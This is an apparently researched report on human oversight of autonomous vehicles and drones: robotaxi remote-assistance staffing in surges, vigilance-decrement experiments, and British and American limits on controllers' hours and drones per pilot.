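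A cap on vehicles per operator strict enough for the surge would be hard to justify on an ordinary day. The company would need at least 67 operators to keep pace with ten times the usual rate of requests, and about 75, or roughly one for every 11 vehicles, to bring the mean wait back below two seconds. On a normal afternoon, those 75 operators would be busy 9% of the time, and having so little to do can make them inattentive.

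Regulators could directly limit how long cars wait for help, which would make companies add staff whenever requests became more frequent. The CPUC has asked whether it should set a response time for passengers' calls to customer support. Waymo opposes this, arguing that staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow and the cars handle more by themselves. It would probably make the same objection to a limit on how long the cars wait.

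A regulator would have to apply a limit on waiting times to every quarter of an hour or so, because a single hour of long waits can block a city yet barely change a monthly figure. If the 800 cars ran around the clock, they would send about 576,000 requests in a normal month. During an hour-long surge, the ten operators would answer 1,200. A company could make the cars wait half an hour for each of those 1,200 answers and still meet a monthly target of 90% answered within ten seconds.

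### Requests with a single cause

The assumption that requests arrive independently is reasonable on an ordinary day, because a badly parked van blocking a car in one district is unrelated to roadworks in another. If all 800 cars sent requests independently, a minute with more than 40 requests would occur less than once a century. A minute with 133 is therefore practically impossible under this model, and a company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will have no plan for one.

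In a power cut, hundreds of autonomous cars meet the same problem within minutes of each other, and because they all run the same software, they tend to react the same way. Human taxi drivers would face the same dark traffic signals, but each would decide alone, without queuing for permission.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. An operator might tell a car to go while the car in front is still waiting for an answer, and the blocked car would then have to ask again. Erlang C leaves out such repeat requests, so it probably understates the wait even when operators can keep up with requests.

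When a single event affects every car, a fleet twice as large sends twice as many requests in the same few minutes, so San Francisco's agencies had good reason to ask for requirements that grow with the fleet. When requests are independent, there is a case for allowing more cars per operator as companies grow. The cars tend to need help at different times, so a large pool of operators copes better than a small one at the same ratio.

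### Reserve staff, smaller fleets and safe stops

Reserve staff would help most in moderate surges. If requests doubled, the company in the example would need about 16 operators instead of ten, and six trained people doing other work in the same building could join within a minute or two. In a tenfold surge, nearly half the fleet could be standing still within five minutes, so people on call at home would arrive too late. A company that operates in several cities could also borrow operators from the quiet ones, if those operators know the streets and rules of the city that needs help. Waymo has more than 100 specialists on call for major incidents, but it doesn't say whether they can answer requests from cars.

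Taking vehicles off the road reduces the number of requests. Zoox also does this, and it works best when a company has advance warning. Waymo tracked a storm in advance in November 2026 and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, although one car still blocked a flooded junction and the water disabled another. A substation fire can't be forecast, so the company has to reduce its fleet after the surge has begun. The company in the example would have to go from 800 cars to fewer than 120 before ten operators could keep up, and a car that is waiting for an answer at a junction can't drive itself to a depot. During the power cut, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension, and Waymo's new alert should help shorten that delay.

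Software that sends fewer requests can work faster than either of these measures, because it needs no extra people and no time to clear the streets. But operators can answer only 20 requests a minute, so the software would have to cut the tenfold surge by more than 85%. If blackout marking halved the surge, 67 requests a minute would still arrive. Removing confirmation checks also reduces safety, because Waymo introduced them to catch mistakes. A car that no longer requests confirmation may misread a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

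The most valuable change would probably be to make cars able to wait for an operator without blocking anyone. A car that gets no answer within, say, 20 seconds could pull over by itself or creep out of the junction to the nearest clear kerb. A long queue would then still delay passengers but would be much less likely to delay an ambulance. This would also work when the cellular network fails, a problem that adding operators can't solve. Narrow streets may have no space to pull over, so a company would have to show how often its cars can do it. The on-road exercises that San Francisco's agencies proposed could test this by cutting the link to the operators and counting how many cars stop in a traffic lane.

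## How long a person can watch a screen: the vigilance experiments

A car stuck at a dark traffic light sends a request for help, but a passenger's fall in an automated shuttle may not trigger one, so somebody has to notice it. People get worse at noticing things the longer they watch. Psychologists have measured this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s. Their experiments show fairly well how soon it begins, but they are much less helpful for deciding how long a remote operator's session or shift should be.

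### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looked for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They had extensive training and good reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth built a simplified version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved the same distance around a plain white surface every second, except that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Volunteers had to report each skip. One group watched for an hour, another for two hours, and a third for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

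*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. In a set of 12 skips, that is roughly one extra miss, which for a radar observer could mean an undetected submarine. The half-hour break restored performance completely.

Mackworth also tried to keep people alert without giving them a break. He told some volunteers to wait for instructions by telephone while they watched. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply after an hour, when a telephone message urged them to try harder. He gave others a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and warned them to expect more signals then. The warning had no effect. If a company only reminds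 its operators to stay alert at the start of a shift, the reminder will probably do little.

Later experiments confirmed that the decline comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found that attention declined only slightly, with essentially all of the decline in about the first 35 minutes. The decline was larger when people had to follow something that moved, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. In a later analysis, he found that at least half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes.

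The size of the loss varies a lot between laboratories. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours.

This early decline makes session limits hard to set. Cutting sessions from three hours to two removes an hour of poor watching, but most of the remaining two hours still comes after the decline.

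### Missing a signal or hesitating to report it

An operator may fail to report an incident because it looks like ordinary traffic, or because the operator has a suspicion but wants more certainty before acting. Signal detection theory separates these causes by counting false alarms as well as correct reports. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

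where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The theory's other quantity is the criterion, which is how sure a person has to be before reporting something.

Suppose an operator reports 85% of incidents at the start of a session and raises a false alarm on 5% of uneventful video clips. Sensitivity is then about 2.7. An hour later the operator reports 75% of incidents. If false alarms have fallen to about 2.2%, sensitivity is still 2.7, and the operator has only become more cautious about reporting. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, sensitivity has dropped to 2.3, and the operator has become worse at recognising incidents.

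Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether people become more cautious about reporting a signal during a watch or less able to detect one. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that people almost always become more cautious. He found that a fall in sensitivity is less common and amounts to about 20% when it occurs. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size was 0.73, which is the change from the first to the last part of the watch divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores.

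Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that volunteers in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so growing caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and, for one group, added the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that the low false-alarm rate is a problem but sides with critics who say Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

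The dispute matters in practice because rest should help an operator whose sensitivity has fallen, while one who has become too cautious may need different expectations. Craig's analysis of 30 studies from the 1970s suggests that people start out expecting too many signals and then lower their rate of reporting to match what they see. A remote operator who comes from a training course full of incidents might do the same on quiet streets. Showing false events on the screen, as some aviation and rail employers do, should counteract this, since people detect frequent signals faster and more accurately. A supervisor who reprimands operators for unnecessary interventions would probably make them more cautious still.

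### Depleted resources or too little to do

The decrement has two main explanations. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Helton and Russell (2015) describe the loss in this theory as affecting specific information-processing resources, not willpower in general. The rival view is that watching demands too little, so people become bored and their minds wander.

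Under the resource theory, performance should decline faster when the task is harder, and several experiments support this. People miss more signals when uneventful images follow one another quickly, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when the images arrive at irregular intervals, probably because they can no longer rest between them. Grier (2003) tested the idea of mindlessness directly with measures of workload and stress and concluded that vigilance takes effort. In other experiments, people became less engaged and more distressed as they watched, and both changes were greater when the task was harder.

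The improvement after Mackworth's telephone message is harder to explain by depleted resources, because the message gave people no rest. In the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people monitor between six and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decrement, although people missed many signals throughout. If watching wore people out, a more complicated display should have made the decline worse. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large experiment and found evidence for lapses, in which people did not respond at all, rather than the apparent fall in sensitivity. This also points towards wandering attention.

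Neither set of results rules out the other explanation. Forcing oneself to keep looking at a dull screen may itself be tiring, which would account for the high workload ratings. A more interesting display can also become too demanding. Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal, while Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only while they stayed low. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results and that several causes often operate together.

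A regulator should therefore not expect one remedy to be enough. Rest would do little for an operator who returns to an empty screen and starts daydreaming again, and extra tasks could overload one already struggling to follow a dozen camera feeds.

### Four hours with four unmanned vehicles

Watching a clock has little in common with supervising a fleet of vehicles, and researchers disagree about whether the decrement carries over. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two positions. Hancock attributes the decrement to the design of laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and notes that real workplaces may not do the same. Warm and colleagues argue that automation reduces operators' work to monitoring and so makes a decrement more likely, however good the display is. They found one in a simulated drone task. In another experiment,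 52 people watched 16 aircraft on a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours and took longer to detect changes as the session went on.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on bored supervisors of unmanned vehicles. Thirty people each spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets. The software planned the routes and needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants worked in groups of three in a mock control room, with snacks, magazines, their phones and the internet. The researchers filmed them and recorded what they were paying attention to.

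On average, people gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time and ignored it completely for 44%. They spent the rest watching while doing something else, such as eating. Full attention declined from the first hour and levelled off in the third. The job required input only about 5% of the time, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, but people spent 11% of the time interacting with the simulation, apparently because they wanted more to do.

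Participants who paid more attention tended to perform better, but the correlation was moderate (0.37) and just missed statistical significance. The top performer concentrated most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the best five were distracted for more than a third. Over the four hours, participants looked at the screen less but generally reacted faster to events generated by the system.

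The targets moved slowly and stayed available until somebody found them, so a person who looked away for five minutes lost some points but could still catch up. A remote operator who looks away while a shuttle closes its doors on a passenger's coat can't catch up later, so the result doesn't show that operators can safely read a book for a third of their shift.

A follow-up by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested whether chimes could bring people's attention back. Nine students supervised four vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days, one with chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to scores. Some participants found them confusing because they sounded when the person was already working. The chimes may have helped the most distracted participant, but one person's result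 is weak evidence.

These nine people were distracted for only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, although the simulator and session length were the same. They scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, which may be part of the reason, but the scores did not predict who performed well. Because the two groups of volunteers differed so much, an average from either one is a poor basis for a session limit.

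### Recent studies of road vehicles

Research on remote operators of road vehicles has mostly compared screens and controls. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 mostly young people used different ways of guiding automated vehicles past roadworks. The paper describes its results as a best case and calls for data on prolonged exposure. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove full-scale vehicles through an obstacle course three times, each time with a different view of the surroundings, while the researchers recorded lap times, collisions and parking accuracy. The experiment took about 45 minutes per person, including practice, so its results can help a company choose a display but don't show how someone drives in the third hour.

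Studies of people in automated cars address fatigue more directly. They look at conditional (L3) automation, where the car drives itself but the person must take over when it asks. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports the finding in its title from a test-track experiment that measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 40 people each spent 50 minutes in a prototype, to test whether a short conversation with an AI agent near the end would counter passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do. The sessions lasted 50 minutes because those in related studies had lasted only about 25. The paper also cites earlier work in which people became sleepier and less vigilant after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving.

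These times fit the early decline in the clock experiments. But a person in the car feels it brake and would be hurt in a crash, while a remote operator sees only a screen. Attention might decline faster at a desk because the operator lacks that physical feedback and risk, or more slowly because the operator may have several vehicles to watch.

### How much a break helps

Mackworth found that a half-hour break after half an hour of watching was enough for a full recovery. Much shorter pauses can also help. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without pauses, they detected fewer steps and pressed the button more slowly over time. A 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In the same year, McCormack interrupted people after 40 minutes and found that their reaction times improved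 more after a longer interruption.

These results don't show how short a break can be and still restore attention completely, or how quickly performance falls again afterwards. If the decline after a break follows the same course as the first, half of the loss would return within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. It could return sooner late in a shift, when fatigue has built up.

The length of sessions and breaks also determines how many people a company needs. The table shows possible schedules for one desk that must always have someone watching. The last column gives the share of watching time that comes after the first 30 minutes of a session, by which point most of the decline has happened.

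| Session | Break | Operators needed per desk | Watching after the first 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.25 | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.25 | 75% |

One-hour sessions with 15-minute breaks take as many operators as two-hour sessions with 30-minute breaks, and less of the watching falls in the period when operators perform worse. The shorter schedule is therefore better if 15 minutes is long enough to recover, which would need testing. Shorter sessions also mean more handovers. After a handover between drone crews, the new crew can understand the situation less well for a while, so a company that changed operators every ten minutes might lose more from the handovers than it gained from the shorter sessions.

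Giving operators a different task would cost less than giving them a rest. Whether it works as well depends partly on which explanation of the decrement is right. If boredom is the problem, almost any change should help, but if watching depletes specific resources, the new task has to use different ones. Switching from watching camera feeds to answering vehicles' requests may then not help, because the operator is still studying traffic scenes on a screen.

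The telephone experiment offers a little evidence that operators should alternate between monitoring and assistance rather than do both at once. The message helped when it came, but people did worse when they had to wait for it while watching the clock. The experiment doesn't show that an hour of answering requests can replace a break, so a cautious rule would count that hour as part of the session.

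### Night work and twelve-hour shifts

A break at the desk can't make up for lost sleep. Researchers often measure the effects of sleep loss with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a timer appears on a screen at unpredictable moments and the person stops it as quickly as possible. Reactions slower than half a second count as lapses. The test usually takes ten minutes or less. A night without sleep and partial sleep loss both have moderate to large effects on the results, and these effects show up even in a three-minute version.

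This matters for remote assistance as well as monitoring, because an operator who answers requests has to react to something that appears without warning. A company could give its night staff the three-minute test before and after a shift. But the test measures simple reactions, so a good result wouldn't prove that someone can judge a complicated junction at four in the morning.

Military drone crews provide the closest long-term evidence from real work. Crews of the American Predator drone work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend much of that time waiting, according to MIT News. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a pilot who described 12 hours over a house "trying to stay awake until someone walks out". A 2006 study found that Predator crews had more fatigue, emotional exhaustion and burnout than crews of other military aircraft in high demand.

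Changing the crews' schedules does not seem to have solved their fatigue. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed crews again in December 2006 for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (2008). The results were "essentially unchanged", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and chronic fatigue remained pervasive. AviationPros' *Research from A.P. Tvaryanas and co-authors in the Area of Fatigue Published* describes a follow-up survey that gave established fatigue questionnaires to 66 shift-working crew members one year after their shifts changed. Air Force shift workers also reported equal fatigue whether they flew or did maintenance, which suggests that the work and rest guidelines for crews did little to reduce fatigue from shift work itself.

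The surveys are good evidence that remote work can be exhausting, but much weaker evidence for a particular limit on hours. The crews worked rotating shifts in combat operations, and a questionnaire can't separate the effects of the twelfth hour from those of a bad night's sleep or a stressful mission. To set a maximum duty period, a regulator would want to know how much more often operators miss something in the twelfth hour than in the eighth, and how much of that difference disappears when they work by day.

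### From the laboratory to a limit

The clock experiments may understate the problem, though critics usually object that their signals are rare and dull. Thirty signals an hour is far more than most remote operators would see if they watched for serious incidents. The more important difference is how long a signal lasts. Broadbent, one of the field's leading researchers, concluded in 1971 that detection declines for brief signals but not for ones that remain visible. A shuttle that has stopped in the road will still be there when the operator looks back, so a lapse in attention delays detection rather than preventing it. Software can do the same for some brief events by keeping an alert on the screen until someone acknowledges it.

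A better reason for doubt is that the volunteers lacked training. Teichner complained that most experiments gave people little practice and tested them only once or twice, although practice considerably reduced missed signals in at least two studies. Fisk and Schneider found no decrement once people had practised a detection task for several hundred trials and could do it automatically. Training probably helps most with events that always look the same, such as an open door. It is less likely to help with unusual traffic scenes, and the radar observers missed submarines despite their training.

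The evidence supports giving remote operators a break or a change of task after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring if they have to catch brief events without an alert. A limit of 20 or 35 minutes would also be reasonable, since performance declines gradually. The experiments don't show how long sessions should be when the software reliably raises lasting alerts. A company that wants longer sessions could insert test events at random times and compare how many its operators catch in the first and second half hours.

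The experiments don't establish a session length for remote assistance either. People in the four-hour study answered prompts faster as time went on, and operators who respond to alerts don't have to search for them. But those prompts were few and simple, so the study is weak evidence about someone who judges forty difficult scenes an hour. The case for protecting these operators' sleep, through minimum rest and limits on the duty period, is stronger, although the studies of sleep loss and drone crews don't establish how many hours either should be.

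Remote driving is different again because the driver acts constantly and sees the result of every movement of the wheel. The vigilance experiments therefore apply poorly to it, except when the operator is waiting between drives or supervising a vehicle that is steering itself. A useful study would measure trained operators' steering and braking every ten minutes during several hours of remote driving, by day and by night, and compare each measurement with the start of the session.

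## Aviation rules: controllers' time at the screen and aircraft per drone pilot

Air traffic controllers, like remote operators, guide machines from screens, and regulators have limited their working time for decades. Britain introduced its scheme in 1992 because of concern that some controllers worked excessive hours and tiring shift patterns, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Drone rules are newer and deal mainly with the number of aircraft per person.

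### Two hours at the position

The current British limits took effect on 7 March 2022 and appear in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021). A controller should handle traffic for no more than two hours without a break. Breaks during or at the end of that period should total at least 30 minutes, and the controller must not control traffic during them.

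The wording allows several short breaks to add up to the half hour. ATNS, South Africa's air traffic control provider, has fatigue guidelines that set a 30-minute minimum for a single break. A rule for remote operators would need to specify whether short breaks can be added together, because three ten-minute breaks give someone less chance to eat or leave the building than one half-hour break.

The CAA counts refresher training in a simulator as time at the position, so an employer can't use it as a break. Other tasks in the control room count towards the duty period. For breaks, the CAA expects a reasonably quiet room away from the operations room.

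The longest duty period depends on the time of day:

| Duty period | When it applies | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Early start | Starts between 05:30 and 06:29 | 8 hours |
| Morning | Starts between 06:30 and 07:59 | 8.5 hours |
| Night | Includes any time between 01:30 and 05:29 | 9.5 hours, ending by 07:30 |
| Any other | All other times | 10 hours |

Sessions are also shorter after an early start. A controller who starts at 05:45 may work for only 90 minutes at a time all day and has to finish by 13:45. For controllers who start between 06:00 and 06:29, the 90-minute limit applies only to the first session. Controllers should not start before 06:00 on two consecutive days, or have more than two early starts in six days.

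Controllers normally get at least 12 hours off between duty periods. After six consecutive days of work, or 50 hours of duty within six days if that comes sooner, they should have 60 hours off. They may work at most two nights in a row, and they normally get 54 hours off after even a single night.

The CAA's numbers are an "acceptable means of compliance", not the law itself. The law requires each air traffic control provider to have a rostering system that manages fatigue. Adopting the CAA's numbers is an accepted way to meet that requirement, but a provider may propose another.

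### Longer sessions in light traffic

The British limit rises to four hours when workload is low and activity comes in bursts. The unit's manager decides when this applies, with a CAA inspector's approval. The break grows in proportion, to 45 minutes after three hours and an hour after four, so controllers rest for the same share of their time but wait longer for each break. ATNS allows two hours at a radar screen and three in prolonged light traffic.

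This makes sense if the main danger is overload or sustained effort. It fits less well with the vigilance experiments, in which people missed signals while very little was happening. A controller at a quiet airport usually knows roughly when the next aircraft is due and will hear its pilot call, whereas someone watching shuttles for a fallen passenger can't know when to expect one. The longer session could therefore suit remote operators who answer requests that reliably trigger an alert, but not those who monitor continuously.

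Air traffic units can also adjust to workload by changing how many controllers share the traffic. In one of the CAA's staffing examples, a small airport has one controller handle both the runway area and approaching aircraft at certain times of day, and splits the work between two positions at other times. The number of aircraft per controller therefore varies during the day rather than following a fixed ratio. A robotaxi company could similarly have one operator cover two districts at three in the morning and add a second operator before the rush hour.

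### The evidence behind the British limits

The CAA tells providers to base their rosters on scientific principles, their own data and best practice. Useful data include opening hours, aircraft movements and workload at each position. The CAA refers providers to ICAO's fatigue manual for the science. The CAA's decision cites no experiment comparing two-hour sessions with shorter or longer ones.

In the vigilance experiments, most of the decline came in about the first 35 minutes, so they don't single out two hours either. But controllers talk to pilots and make decisions throughout a busy session, which is quite different from waiting for a pointer to skip. The two-hour limit is best understood as a long-established practical boundary. Its age makes it a reasonable starting point for remote assistance but isn't evidence that performance stays safe for the full two hours.

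Operational convenience also influenced the British rules. When the CAA restored its 1992 definition of night (midnight to 05:59), it wrote that the European definition would have "significant deleterious effects" on British operations and no conceivable benefit. It gave no fatigue measurements to support this.

IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, argues for a maximum of 32 working hours a week. It cites research by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL in which reaction times gradually worsened at an average of 40 hours a week, breaks included. British rules allow 200 hours of duty in 30 days, excluding time on call, or about 47 hours a week. The research suggests that capping session length doesn't prevent all fatigue, but a gradual decline at 40 hours doesn't establish 32 as the right limit, and IFATCA's members would benefit from shorter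 hours.

### European and American limits

European Union law requires a controller's roster to specify eight values, but lets the provider choose the numbers. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lists the longest time without a break, the ratio of duty to breaks, the longest duty period and the minimum rest. The other four cover consecutive working days, consecutive nights, rest after a night duty and the number of rest periods in a roster cycle.

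Britain kept this regulation when it left the EU and added its own numbers. According to the CAA's guidance on fatigue in air traffic management, some providers have the resources to work out suitable values themselves, while others may not. New providers must submit their rostering system to the CAA for approval. Robotaxi companies vary in the same way. A large one could measure its operators' performance hour by hour, but a start-up with six operators would learn little from its own data and would need a number from the regulator.

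The US federal regulation on tower controllers' hours, 14 CFR 65.47, is simpler. It limits controllers to ten consecutive hours of duty, except in an emergency. They also can't work more than ten hours in any 24 without at least eight hours' rest, and must have one full day off in every seven days. The regulation sets no maximum time at the screen.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most American controllers, has lengthened their rest periods through its own staffing rules. In April 2024, after a panel of three scientists reviewed controller fatigue, it announced that the minimum time off between shifts would rise from nine hours to ten, with 12 required before a midnight shift. The FAA and the controllers' union then agreed to require 12 hours off after a midnight shift as well, and to limit consecutive overtime shifts.

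The panel was concerned about sleep, especially where rosters moved people from evening to day to midnight shifts within a week. An operator who finishes at 14:00 and returns at 22:00 gets the eight hours off that the federal regulation requires, but not the ten that the FAA announced in 2024.

### How many staff the breaks require

Someone has to take over whenever a controller rests. The CAA gives a formula for estimating the minimum number of controllers:

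C = N × D / (365 − R), rounded up

N is the number of people who must attend each day, including those who relieve others for breaks. D is the number of days a year the unit is open, and R is the number of days a year each person is unavailable. In the CAA's example, two positions open from 06:00 to 22:00 need six people a day. If each person is unavailable for 120 days a year, the unit must employ nine controllers.

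A hypothetical remote operations centre has ten desks and runs around the clock in three eight-hour shifts. If operators rest for 30 minutes after every two hours of work, each is at a desk 80% of the time, so the centre needs 13 people per shift, or 39 a day. If each employee also gets the CAA's 120 days off a year, the company needs 59 employees, compared with 45 if nobody took breaks. This estimate does not allow for sickness, and the British restrictions on night work could raise it further.

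People on call could help in a surge, but the British guidance also limits their hours. A period on call from home can last at most 20 hours, and each hour at work counts double. Someone on call since 07:00 who comes in at 17:00 has used ten hours, so they can work only until 22:00. If a robotaxi company had used this rule during the San Francisco power cut, people on call since 07:00 who came in when requests surged at about 17:00 would have had to leave at about 22:00.

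### One drone per pilot

Section 107.35 of the US federal aviation regulations prohibits one person from being the pilot in command of more than one small drone at a time. The same limit applies to visual observers, who watch the aircraft and the sky around it without touching the controls. Observers stand within sight of the drone and are not remote operators in the way that control room staff are.

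The FAA can waive the limit if it finds that the proposed flights will be safe, and it can attach conditions. Flying beyond the pilot's sight is restricted separately, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that most commercial drones still need an individual waiver for it. A company that wants one pilot to fly several drones out of sight under these rules therefore needs both restrictions waived.

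Drone deliveries are usually approved under another set of rules, the one for small airlines and charter companies (Part 135). These approvals also depend on the company, its aircraft and the area. If the FAA lets one delivery company assign a certain number of drones to each pilot, a competitor with less capable drones can't simply adopt the same ratio. The conditions matter as much as the number, because a drone that can avoid other aircraft and choose a landing place needs far less from its pilot than one that relies on the pilot for those decisions.

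### Aircraft per person under Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It covers deliveries, farm work, surveying and other flights, mostly below 400 feet. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), the proposal is more than 700 pages long and received over 3,000 public comments. Everything below describes the proposal, which was not in force as of 3 December 2026.

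Each company operating drones would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety of all its flights. Flight coordinators would oversee individual aircraft. Neither would need a pilot's certificate or an FAA medical certificate. The FAA reasons that pilots matter less as drones fly themselves, so responsibility should move from individuals to companies (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

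A coordinator could change a drone's speed, height or heading with buttons or a touchscreen, but could not fly it with a joystick. The job would combine remote monitoring with something close to remote assistance. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the drone's make and model, supervised by a qualified person, in the previous 12 months.

The proposal sets no fixed ratio of aircraft to coordinators. Aviation lawyer Nilsson explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal conditions and in an emergency, as assessed under FAA-approved standards. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

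The wording on emergencies could greatly lower the permitted number of drones. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones, each of which needs a minute of attention every 40 minutes. On an ordinary day, the coordinator is busy half the time. If a thunderstorm approaches and every drone needs a one-minute decision within five minutes, the coordinator has time for only five. If the drones can return or land on their own, 20 may still be safe, but the company should have to show this in a test where all 20 do so at once.

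Under the proposal, a coordinator could supervise several aircraft only as the manufacturer allows, DroneXL reports. According to the FAA, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and write the operating limitations. Manufacturers know their aircraft well, but they also have a commercial reason to advertise a high number of aircraft per coordinator, so the FAA's review of the evidence would matter.

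The proposal may not require a coordinator for every flight. DroneXL reads it as requiring one only if the manufacturer's instructions do, which could allow drones to fly with nobody watching. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), written when the association had only begun to study the proposal, describes a coordinator as necessary for every operator. If DroneXL is right, a limit on aircraft per coordinator would not apply to the most automated flights.

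Permits for lower-risk flights would also cap the size of a company's fleet, but that cap wouldn't set the number of aircraft per coordinator. A company with a permit for 20 aircraft might have one coordinator on duty or five.

### Fourteen-hour days

Part 108 proposes fixed limits on working time. The table compares these limits, as summarised by the National Agricultural Aviation Association, with the British limits for controllers.

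| Limit | British controllers | Drone staff under proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 2 hours, or 4 in light traffic | No limit in the duty and rest provisions |
| Duty period | 10 hours, or less for early, morning and night duties | 14 hours |
| Rest before the next duty period | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Total duty | 50 hours in six days | 50 hours a week |
| Longer rest | 60 hours after six days or 50 hours of duty | One day a week |

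The weekly totals are similar, but the drone limits allow the hours to fall much closer together. A coordinator could work from 06:00 to 20:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with ten hours off each night, and then work eight hours on Thursday. An hour's journey each way and an hour for meals and washing would leave at most seven hours for sleep. Under the British limit, a controller would have to stop at least four hours earlier on each of the 14-hour days.

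The same 14 hours would apply by day and by night. With no session limit, a coordinator could spend most of the shift watching a screen without breaching these provisions, unless the company's own procedures required a break. Automation may lighten the work, but the drone crew studies give little reason to assume that long, quiet shifts are restful.

The FAA's case for relying on automation is stronger for the number of aircraft per pilot than for working hours. Better software can let one person handle more drones by reducing how often each one needs help, but the person who responds still needs sleep. Ten hours of rest and a weekly day off would give that person at least some protection. Most remote operators of ground vehicles currently have no such protection in any rule written for their work.

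### A final rule still under review

The FAA has missed two deadlines for Part 108 and was close to a third in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA published the proposal in August 2025, after the legal deadline of September 2024. A presidential order called for a final rule by 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) says the FAA missed that date mainly because of a dispute about which aircraft should give way. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones.

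On 10 July, the FAA sent a final version to the White House office that reviews regulations. Its content was not public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). Ryan reports that the version was still under review on 3 December, four days before the same law's deadline for the final rule.

Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether the limits on hours or aircraft per person have changed. In January the FAA reopened the comment period with a notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, in which it asked only about right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft visible to one another. The notice gives no sign of a planned change to the staffing provisions, but the final rule could still change them.

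Part 108 would also end new waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight under the existing small-drone rules. Companies that now negotiate their own conditions would have to move to the new system, including its limits on hours, once their waivers expired.

European and British rules also decide mostly case by case how many drones each pilot may fly. A company that wants to fly beyond the pilot's sight normally assesses the risks and applies for an authorisation, which can limit that number. The shared European regulation, which Britain kept, bars pilots from flying when they are unfit because of fatigue, but it sets no maximum hours. Tired pilots therefore have to judge their own fitness, often while an employer waits for their decision. The American proposal is stricter on this point, even though it allows a 14-hour day.

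### Robots that can stop

Airports can hold departures on the ground, but aircraft already in flight keep moving and using fuel, so a controller whose two hours are up has to stay until a colleague takes over. A sidewalk delivery robot can often wait at the edge of the pavement, so its operator's session limit could be stricter than a controller's. Software could stop sending the operator new work shortly before the limit and, at the limit, park any robot that no other operator has taken over.

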